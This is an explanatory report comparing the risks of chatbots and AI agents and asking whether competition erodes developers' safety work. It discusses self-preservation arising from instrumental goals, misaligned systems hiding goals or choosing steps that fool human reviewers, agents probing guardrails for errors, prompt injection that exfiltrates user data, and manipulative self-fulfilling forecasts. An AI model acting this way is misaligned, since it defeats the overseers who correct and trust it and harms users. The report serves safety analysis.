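# Are chatbots less dangerous than AI agents, and does competition make developers neglect safety?

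## What is the difference between a chatbot and an AI agent, and what would count as cutting corners?

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text. Companies first offered these models to the public as chatbots, which answer a person's messages. They now also sell them as AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites, writing and running software, sending messages and, in some cases, spending money. Researchers disagree about how much the move from chatbots to agents adds to catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A separate dispute is whether competition leads companies to devote less time, money or care to safety than they otherwise would, as critics claim. The disputes overlap because customers will pay for the work agents do, so competition also pushes companies to turn chatbots into agents.

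### From text to action

A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build a reply. Developers train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Its output is still text, which has no effect on the world until a person or another program acts on it.

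In this report, a chatbot is a language model whose only output is a reply that a person reads and may act on. An AI agent is a system built on a model that takes many actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human approval of each. Turning a chatbot into an agent depends largely on scaffolding, the software around the model that feeds it results, gives it memory and carries out the actions it chooses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international panel of experts, scaffolding lets agents plan and pursue goals with much less human oversight. A system's affordances are the actions open to it, such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

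Suppose someone needs a flight to London for a three-day meeting, on a fixed budget. A plain chatbot can suggest an airline, a good day to travel and a likely price, using only patterns in its training text. It can't look up today's fares or book a ticket, so the traveller has to do everything outside the chat. The traveller opens the airline's website, finds the suggested flight full, tells the chatbot, reads a second suggestion and pays for the ticket.

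The same model can do the job as an agent. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out the loop, which for the London trip would run as follows:

1. The scaffolding sends the model the traveller's request, together with a description of each available tool, for example a flight search that needs two airports and a date.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the flight search and fills in the airports and the date.
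3. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model processes the whole conversation again and produces its next output, which may be a search for a later flight or a call to the booking tool.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it.

"The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. It receives the tool's description but not the code behind it. A programmer can turn the booking agent back into an adviser by deleting the booking tool from the list, without changing the model.

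Agency lies partly in the model's training, not only in the scaffolding. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the same tool formats for common operations, such as running commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and it reports that Claude uses those tools more reliably as a result. A developer that expects to sell agents trains its models for agents' work, and taking the tools away afterwards does not undo that training.

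Agents can already complete a booking like the London one. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes an agent that searched for, booked and paid for a seat on a real flight. The customer had approved the specific flight and fare beforehand, the payment system checked the charge against that approval, and the agent never saw the card number.

### Agency as a matter of degree

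In early 2025, Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* described most available agents as confined to monotonous work such as writing code or filing expense reports. By late 2026, the leading products were both chatbots and agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists three modes in one application: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks that end in a finished product, and Codex for software. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, serves all three on the more expensive plans, though some of the company's other models run only in Work and Codex. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* explains that both Chat and Work can use plugins that connect them to outside services such as Gmail, so even the modes are not cleanly separated. Google has placed an agent called Spark inside its Gemini chatbot app, and its *Use Gemini Spark to manage your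 tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives planning and managing a business trip to London as a sample task.

Asking whether ChatGPT "is" a chatbot or an agent therefore has little point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple. What varies is how much agency a given set-up has, and four scales capture most of what matters for safety:

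| System | Affordances | Length of task | Human approval | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Text for a reader | One reply | A person decides on every action | Low, so far as anyone can tell |
| Chatbot with web search | Text, plus reading web pages | Seconds or minutes, several searches | None for each search; a person acts on the answer | Low; each search may depend on the last |
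| Coding agent | Editing files, running commands and tests | Minutes to hours | A person sets permissions and reviews the result | Moderate; the agent works until the code does what the user asked |
| Group of long-running agents | Browsers, code, accounts, messages to one another | Hours, or indefinitely on a schedule | Occasional, for selected actions | High with respect to the assigned goal |

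These placings are rough judgements, and individual products will sit higher or lower. Some existing products already fit the last row. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a guide for the Californian university's staff and students, notes that Work can hand parts of a complex task to sub-agents, and Gemini Spark users can run up to 15 tasks at a time.

Affordances can change from month to month while the model stays the same. When OpenAI launched a remote browser for ChatGPT in July 2026, ChatGPT could use it to search for flights on public websites but not to sign in or pay, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Affordances also depend on other companies. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced that the airline would block unauthorised personal agents from its booking systems, citing exposed passwords and unintended purchases. Southwest,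 by contrast, lets ChatGPT users view its flights, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

Human approval is hard to measure. Developers commonly require it only for actions that are difficult to undo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites, and says that these measures do not remove all risk. Google warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. How well an approval step protects the user also depends on how carefully they read what is on the screen.

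Goal-directedness, the tendency to choose outputs for the effects they will have on the world, is the most uncertain of the four. A help page can list an agent's tools and approval rules, but researchers have to infer goal-directedness from behaviour. It is also distinct from having many tools or working on long tasks, though both make goal-directed behaviour more useful and more consequential. An agent may complete a forty-step booking by following a learned routine, while a chatbot with no tools could in principle choose its words to keep a user talking.

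The philosophers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a closely related scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. It rates systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, gets a 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one point higher on each of these and the same on generality. Claude 3.5 was also a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding tools. Under this scheme, a chatbot that can act only through people still has some efficacy, because it influences what they think and do. The paper ranks intermediate influence through people level with constrained power over physical objects.

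### What "less dangerous" could mean

An AI system could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse, an accident or misalignment. In misuse, a person intends harm and the system helps, for instance with the design of a weapon. In an accident, the people mean well and the system pursues the intended aim, but something goes wrong, as when an agent that maintains software for a power grid deletes the wrong files. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. On the London trip, misuse would be buying the ticket with a stolen card, and an accident would be booking the wrong month. It would be misalignment if the agent cancelled the traveller's other appointments to reduce the cost, because its training had rewarded low costs above everything else.

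The most severe misalignment scenarios involve instrumental goals, such as getting money or computing power or staying in operation, which are useful for almost any final goal. A system that pursued them competently might resist correction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told Scientific American that he sees "a really clear path" from agents that plan well to a loss of human control. His forecast needs a supporting argument, but it explains why many researchers consider agency itself dangerous, apart from any harm that users intend.

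A single case can involve both misuse and a failure of the system itself. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them and send out its user's private data. The attacker is misusing someone else's system, but the attack succeeds only because the system fails to distinguish its user's instructions from the attacker's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda written by an international group of researchers, links powerful agents to acute misuse, loss of control, and crises of accountability, in which it is unclear who must answer for what an agent did.

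Which of the two is less dangerous depends, too, on what one counts. The phrase can refer to harm per use, to total harm or to the worst case. Expected total harm is the number of uses, multiplied by the chance of a harmful event in each use, multiplied by the average size of the harm:

*total harm = uses × chance per use × average harm*

If, to use invented figures, a chatbot holds a billion conversations and one in ten million leads to a serious harm, it will cause about 100 such harms. If an agent carries out a million tasks and one in 100,000 leads to a harm of the same size, it will cause about 10. The agent is a hundred times more dangerous per use, but the chatbot does ten times more harm in total. If people came to use agents as often as chatbots, the agent would do more total harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly observe that a system's impact rises steeply once it becomes part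 of a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Systems that could take very few kinds of action have contributed to large harms before. In the 2010s, Facebook's ranking algorithms had the goal of keeping users engaged and could only select what people saw. According to Scientific American, they promoted hateful content about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, which helped fuel an ethnic cleansing campaign that killed thousands.

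Harm per use and expected total harm are both poor measures of the worst case. One product may regularly cause small losses but have no plausible way of causing a disaster, while another may behave well for years and still carry a small chance of irreversible harm. The worst case matters most for catastrophic risk, and a product's everyday record is the weakest guide to it.

### What would count as cutting corners

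The companies in question are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current capability. Scientific American described their industry as one that "has tended to prioritize speed over safety". Testing such a claim requires things that can be counted or compared. One is safety investment, meaning the staff, computing power, money and calendar time that a company devotes to finding and reducing a model's dangers. Two kinds of document that developers publish are also relevant. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when they appear, and a system card describes a model's tests, abilities and risks.

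| Measure | What cutting corners would look like | Another possible reason for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Fewer days between a near-final model and its release, or less access for outside testers | Automated tests that cover the same ground faster |
| Share of staff or computing power | A smaller fraction for safety work | Rapid growth elsewhere in the company, with safety teams also growing |
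| Release standards | A higher danger threshold, or weaker safeguards required for the same danger | New evidence that the old threshold was too strict |
| Public reports | A system card that is late, thin or absent | A minor update that the company does not regard as a new model |

Percentages are especially easy to misread. A company that goes from 50 safety researchers among 500 employees to 100 among 2,000 has doubled its safety team but halved the team's share of staff. Whether that is neglect depends on how much work the new models create for the 100 researchers. All of these figures measure effort or disclosure, not how safe the product is, since a developer can spend a long time testing for the wrong thing and find nothing. Missing reports are also hard to judge for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that the field generally lacks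 standardised safety practices, so people can disagree about what a developer should have published.

A tester can check a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with ones that people wrote. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that agents with complex goals are harder to check because they may plan far ahead, adapt to circumstances and trade one aim against another in ways that a human evaluator struggles to follow. A company that tests a chatbot for four weeks and then an agent for four weeks has kept its testing time constant, but it has probably examined a smaller share of what the agent can do.

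A real fall in one of these measures may have causes other than competition. Managers may have come to believe that the danger is smaller, or the company may have run short of money, lost key staff for personal reasons or responded to a change of government. Attributing the fall to competition requires an estimate of what the same company would have done with weaker rivals, which nobody observes directly. Stronger evidence includes a testing period that shrinks just after a rival announces a launch, internal documents in which employees give the rival as the reason, comparisons between firms under more and less pressure, and experiments in which researchers vary the competition themselves.

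It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook an effect of competition. Suppose a developer keeps its testing period at four weeks for two generations of models, but would have extended it to eight without rivals. Competition has then halved the testing it would have done, even though no published figure has fallen.

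## Why might a system that only answers questions be safer, and does the argument hold?

An agent deserves more testing than a chatbot only if it is more dangerous. For misalignment, the usual reason for thinking so is that a system which only answers questions lacks what a catastrophe requires:

1. A catastrophe through misalignment requires a system with goals, enough intelligence to pursue them against human resistance, and affordances with which to act on the world.
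2. A pure predictor, which only estimates what is true or what comes next, has no goals.
3. A system without goals has no instrumental goals, so it has nothing to gain by deceiving people, gathering resources or avoiding shutdown.
4. A person stands between the system's answer and the world, so the system has few affordances.
5. A system that only answers questions is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, even if it is very intelligent.

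Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, name the same three ingredients of agency and treat each as a matter of degree. If a catastrophe needs all three, removing any one of them would prevent it. The argument claims that a system that only answers questions lacks both goals and affordances, so it would still hold if only one of those claims were true. It covers only misalignment, because a person who wants to build a weapon already has a goal and can act on the system's answers.

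The claim about instrumental goals reverses an older argument about why goals are dangerous. Suppose a system has the goal of maximizing a factory's output and chooses plans by predicting how much output each would produce. Plans in which the operators switch it off or give it a new goal score badly, because it would stop working on output. Plans that give it more money or computing power score well, because they open up more ways to raise output. The system would therefore favor plans that keep it running, even if nobody programmed it to want to survive. Most other goals would produce a similar ranking, which is why Bengio and colleagues expect self-preservation to emerge even from goals that look harmless. A system weaker than its operators would do best to hide such a goal until it could act on it, and a stronger one might try to end its dependence on people.

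In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputes how far this reasoning extends. He accepts that a wide range of goals leads to instrumental goals but denies that all goals do. For example, a system that only has to translate one page with a fixed amount of computing power has little use for money and no reason to keep running after it finishes.

### Tools, oracles, services, simulators and the Scientist AI

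The best-known early proposal came from someone outside the field, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, addressed a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute hoped that designers could give a superintelligent system a goal compatible with human values. Karnofsky put the chance that such a system would lead to disaster above 90%, even if its designers had checked their work and believed it airtight. He thought it safer to build what he called a tool.

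Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and tricking the user into taking it would serve no purpose. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve a given aim, based on the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. The difference can be as small as whether the program's last line is "report" or "execute". Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software. He suspected, without much confidence, that the same would be true of general intelligence.

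Critics had told him that a powerful tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool can work from a fixed set of data and recommend collecting more, leaving that decision to a person.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine a system that looks the same from outside. They call it an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky took their oracle to be an agent trapped in a box, with possibly flawed goals that its keepers have to contain. Because such an oracle has goals, its safety depends entirely on how little it can do. Armstrong and his coauthors found that even this narrow system is hard to control.

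Drexler pictures advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single mind. In his account, developers make products that perform tasks, and enough of these services together could match a superintelligent agent, including at developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others. He gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe, because a system can draw on wide knowledge of the world and still use it only to translate. Such a service has an aim, but it is bounded and ends with the task. Drexler also devotes a chapter to the "ample risks" of these services, including that they could help bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent.

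None of these proposals was about today's chatbots. The "simulators" account, from 2022, starts from language models themselves. As *Simulators vs Agents*, a 2025 series of essays, summarises it, a language model compresses a vast amount of writing and uses the patterns to simulate whatever produced the text. Given the opening chapters of a detective novel, a model will continue the detective's plan to catch the killer, because that is how such novels go. The model can do this without having a goal of its own. The essays apply this mainly to base models, which developers have trained only to predict text.

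Bengio and colleagues consider imitation itself dangerous, because a system that imitates people may also pick up their deception and their instinct for self-preservation. Their alternative, the "Scientist AI", would explain what people write without learning to write like them. For example, if a company's web page calls its drug harmless, an imitator learns to write similar pages, while the Scientist AI would weigh possible reasons the company published it, including that the drug is harmless and that the company wants to sell it.

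In the proposed design, a world model generates theories that could account for the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data equally well but disagree about whether a bridge will hold, the answer should reflect that uncertainty. Training would aim at a mathematical target with a single best solution, the correct probability of each answer given the question and its context. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and so make it safer. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems deceive more often as developers use more computing power to train them. However, their guarantee holds only in the limit, which any real system would only approximate. The paper describes a research plan and makes its case without equations, so "safe by design" refers to a proposal rather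 than a working system.

They see the Scientist AI as an aid to human researchers and, later, a safer way to develop superintelligent systems. It could also act as a check on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and software would block the action if any probability exceeded a limit set by people. For example, an agent managing a power grid might propose a command with an estimated 2% chance of causing a blackout. If the limit were 0.01%, the software would block the command.

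### What a human reviewer adds

With a chatbot, a person does the checking. How much that adds to safety depends on how many steps there are and how many of the bad ones the person catches. Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 steps and that each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the rest. If nobody reviews them, the chance of at least one harmful step is:

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

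If a reviewer stops nine in ten harmful steps, the chance of harm per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the same formula gives 9.5%.

| Share of harmful steps the reviewer stops | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| None (approves without reading) | 63% |
| Half | 39% |
| Nine in ten | 9.5% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 1% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a safeguard can be in place and still not work. At 30 seconds a step, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to read all 1,000 steps and would find about one harmful one. Many people would stop reading long before then. A plain chatbot avoids part of the problem because the user has to carry out each step instead of just clicking "approve", which also limits the number of steps to what a person has time for.

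The assumption that harmful steps occur independently also matters. If there is instead a 0.1% chance that a hidden flaw makes every step harmful, the average is still one harmful step per thousand, but either all the steps are harmful or none are. A reviewer who can halt the whole run then does much better, with a 90% chance of catching the first harmful step and a 99% chance of catching at least one of the first two.

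Deception has the opposite effect. A reviewer may stop nine in ten ordinary mistakes but almost none of the steps that a misaligned system has chosen because they look harmless. The risk then climbs back towards 63%. The reviewer can also miss a harmful plan if each step is acceptable on its own. An automatic guardrail would check every step without tiring, but an agent that keeps searching for actions the guardrail lets through may find the guardrail's errors too.

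### Does a predictor really lack goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He objected that "show the user a plan" is an English phrase, and a program needs an exact rule for choosing what to show. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up and ends their own life, so the prediction proves accurate and the disease is gone at no cost. If the rule scores answers by how good the outcome is, the system may tell the patient something false that leads to a better result. If the rule scores them by how happy the patient is, the system favours persuading the patient to take drugs.

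Each of these rules scores an answer by what happens after someone reads it. Drexler replies that a system can give very good advice without choosing its words for their power to persuade. It can estimate what would happen if the patient took each treatment, then list the options with their costs, benefits and risks. The calculation leaves out the list's effect on the patient's decision, so the system gains nothing by manipulating the patient. This seems to meet the objection if the designers control what the system scores. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

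Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful planner would work internally like Google Maps. No program can check every possible action, so it has to search selectively, and the plan it finds depends on the search method as well as the stated aim. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A system that planned better than people would have to invent its own methods, which its designers might not understand. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and reporting would remain, but the calculation would no longer be transparent.

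Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted he had made little progress on stating precisely what human approval adds. His reply shows that building a safe tool requires much of the same expertise as building a safe agent, but not that a tool is as dangerous as an equally capable agent.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Suppose that publishing a forecast of 30% leaves the chance of failure at 30%, while publishing a forecast of 99% starts a bank run and raises the chance to 99%. Both forecasts match the resulting odds. A common scoring rule takes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which averages *p* × (1 − *p*) when the forecast *p* matches the odds. The expected error is therefore 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about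 0.01 for the 99% forecast. If developers kept whichever system had the lowest error on its own published forecasts, they would favor the one that causes the bank run.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists related failures. A question-answering system might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict.

All of this depends on how developers train the system. One that learns only from text written in the past gains nothing by influencing the future, because its output cannot alter the text it has to predict. For systems whose forecasts people will use, Bengio and colleagues propose counterfactual questions, which the Scientist AI would answer as if it did not exist, or as if its answers had no effect on the rest of the world. It would then put the bank's chance of failure at 30%. A second copy of the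 system could hold back answers whose influence would breach ethical guidelines, such as a forecast likely to sway an election. These measures remove the reward for influence, but the forecasts people see can still affect events. If customers panic at 30%, the bank may fail anyway, and the forecast will have been too low.

Present-day chatbots face a more direct objection, because developers train them by reinforcement learning after training them to predict text. The model produces replies, people or software score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can produce an unintended goal. In goal misspecification, the score rewards the wrong thing, as when raters who can't check a medical answer prefer the one that sounds more confident. In goal misgeneralisation, the score rewards the right thing, but the model learns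 a goal that matches it during training and departs from it later, so tests that resemble the training may not reveal the problem.

Drexler warns against concluding too much from the word "reward". A reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model, and he argues that systems trained this way do not seek rewards and need not be agents, though he still considers them potentially dangerous. Training a model with rewards therefore doesn't show that it pursues them, but the training could have produced some other goal. That is more likely when the training tasks have many steps, because a model scores better on them if it chooses early actions for their later effects. A chatbot that gives single replies has less need to plan ahead like this, unless its developer has also trained the model to work as an agent.

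A model can also produce goal-directed text without having a goal of its own. If a user asks for a scene in which an imprisoned AI talks its guard into opening the door, a capable model will write persuasive lines, and they may work on a real guard. The usual reply is that the character exists only in the text, so it cannot save money, wait for a better moment or remember yesterday's conversation. This does limit a chatbot without memory, but scaffolding that supplies memory and tools removes much of the limit. *Simulators vs Agents* adds that a system may behave well because it is simulating a well-behaved character, without being aligned itself. If so, months of polite conversation are weak evidence of how the same model will behave when an unusual prompt leads it to simulate a different character.

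Something like self-preservation could arise even without a goal. Drexler compares such tendencies to tropisms, the automatic movements by which plants grow towards light. If companies retire the chatbots that users abandon and keep the ones that users can't bear to lose, the surviving chatbots will be hard to switch off, though none of them planned it. Drexler distinguishes this from an agent with a "will". The difference matters in the worst case because a tropism does not anticipate countermeasures, so people who notice it can correct it more easily than they could outwit a planner.

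### Does a person really stand in the way?

Removing a system's power to act doesn't change its plan. In Karnofsky's scheme, the tool and the agent perform the same calculation and arrive at the same best action. If the highest-scoring plan for the factory involves buying up computing power and making the controls harder to switch off, a tool asked for the best plan will recommend those steps. These instrumental steps come from the problem and require no motive in the system. But the tool gives somebody a chance to read the plan and refuse it.

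The chance to review a plan before acting on it does little good if the reader can't judge the plan. Yudkowsky imagines a system that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. No human expert can confirm unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking the system to explain its answer may not help. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, could justify a move only with a search through billions of possible continuations. A cancer patient would have to trust the system's answer or do without it, and the most valuable answers will often be the hardest to check.

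There are partial remedies. Karnofsky's tool would report the intermediate outcomes it expects, which people could test one at a time before going further. Bengio and colleagues would let a person or a second AI question each step of an argument, much as scientists do in peer review. Drexler argues that a planning system can divide a large design into smaller tasks that people can oversee, and that several oracles could check one another. He considers collusion between them fragile and easy to disrupt. All three remedies take time, so a user in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. They also work better for a bridge design, which engineers can model and load-test, than for advice on winning an election.

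A system that only produces text can still act through the people who read it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate a total lack of affordances, or ways to act on the world, with a person who has locked-in syndrome and is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Yet the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who had the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid, because someone was willing to write down what he meant. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act through its human operators. They consider internet access a much larger step, and point out that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. Chatbots could clearly cause some harm through their users, but how much they cause in practice has to be measured.

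People can also supply the agency the system lacks, most simply by asking it to help with a harmful aim. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, chose its target and planned the operation, so the worm needed no strategic aims of its own. With a capable enough answering system, a small group might need far less expertise to do something comparable, and this could happen before anyone had built an AI that plans well by itself. Still, relying on human direction imposes limits that thousands of autonomous agents would not share. One person can guide only a few operations at once, and a group has to communicate, recruit and buy equipment, which the police could detect.

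Someone can also turn a question-answering system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain how this could happen even to the Scientist AI. A person asks it what to do next to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, tells it what happened, and repeats. An agent booking the flight to London runs the same loop, but with software scaffolding in place of the person. If a short program replaces the person here too, nobody is left to refuse to carry out an answer. The remedies they propose are guardrails, tight security around the system and legal restrictions, none of which is part of the predictor.

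Karnofsky had a different answer to the worry that people would build agents to get ahead of rivals. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent for that reason would be unlikely to slow down to apply anyone's theory of safe goals, so society would need security measures to stop such people. He may be right about reckless programmers, but ordinary companies also choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Their customers want the work done, and they have commercial reasons to add tools to their systems a few at a time.

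### Which parts survive

Here, an ideal predictor is a system that reports correct probabilities and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. Today's chatbots differ from that ideal in several ways.

| Claim | Ideal predictor | Chatbot as now trained |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through misalignment needs goals, intelligence and affordances | Plausible for a deliberate takeover; other kinds of catastrophe remain | The same |
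| The system has no goals | Holds | Uncertain, because training rewards replies that people like and, in many models, tasks completed over many steps |
| It has no instrumental goals | Holds for the system, though its plans may contain instrumental steps | Uncertain for the same reason; the chatbot may also play a character that has them |
| A person stands between answer and action | Holds only while a person reads, understands and is free to refuse | Holds for a plain chatbot with an attentive user; weakens with every tool that needs no approval |

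The argument holds for the ideal predictor as long as people don't run it in a loop and can judge what it tells them. The case that chatbots have no goals is much weaker, because developers have trained them for things other than prediction. Even so, a chatbot with an unintended goal and no tools can pursue it only by influencing people in conversation, some of whom will notice or refuse, while an agent with the same goal and a company's passwords can act without persuading anyone.

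The comparison therefore favours the chatbot when both systems use the same model and differ only in the actions available to them. It gives much less support to the claim that a particular chatbot is safe, or that a very capable chatbot is safer than a weak agent.

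## How much harm can a chatbot do through the people who use it?

A chatbot may supply knowledge to a user who already wants to do harm, or the conversation may change what the user believes or wants. Researchers have tested the first possibility mainly in biology and the second mainly in politics and fundraising. Evidence about harm to the users themselves comes mostly from lawsuits and chatbot companies' own counts.

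### Help with biological weapons

Developers worry about biological weapons because a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more people than an attacker could reach alone. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with their other resources. A chatbot's answer may look alarming but provide little uplift if the reader could have found the same facts with a search engine.

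*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory. For the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were recruited for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked through tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the best models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but were told only the goal of each task. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which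 group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The team had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. An effect that large is unlikely given the result, but a moderate one is still possible.

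The researchers also pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that access to the models made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no benefit or even hindered people. This analysis deserves less trust because the researchers devised it only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. Still, the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded stages. Its lead was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

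One problem was that novices struggled to get accurate answers. On one of the core tasks, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands.

Models helped much more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of such tasks relevant to biological security. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). These tests end once a novice gives the correct answer, whereas in a laboratory days of manual work follow. The internet group in the laboratory trial also had eight weeks to look up what the other group could ask a model, which may have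 further narrowed the gap between the two groups.

By 2026, developers were describing their newer models in stronger terms. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic had written that an earlier model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it ran without safeguards. SecureBio, an outside tester, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, the OpenAI model outperformed every model it had tested before.

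These judgements are compatible with the trial's result. They concern models about a year newer than those in the trial, and Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerns well-resourced attackers, who may have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic also ran most of its tests in-house and judged overall that a model could help, whereas Hong and colleagues counted the people who had finished the work. A company that must choose safeguards before release has good reason to assume the worse case. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

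Trials are also too slow to run for every release. METR (2026), a testing organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, reports that four new frontier models came out during the trial. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quick tests that companies run before each release still predict what people can do with the models.

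The public does not normally get the unfiltered help that the trial's participants had. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.1 to the public as Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block dangerous biology requests, and offers the less restricted version only to customers it has vetted. A filter like this can prevent harm from a chatbot by blocking the dangerous answer, but it doesn't stop someone who gets around it or uses a model without one.

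### Changing minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive models and people were in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a model or a person who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a model or a person. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

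| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers then coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their coached performance was the best of any human group, but the improvement on their earlier results was small enough that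 it could have been due to chance.

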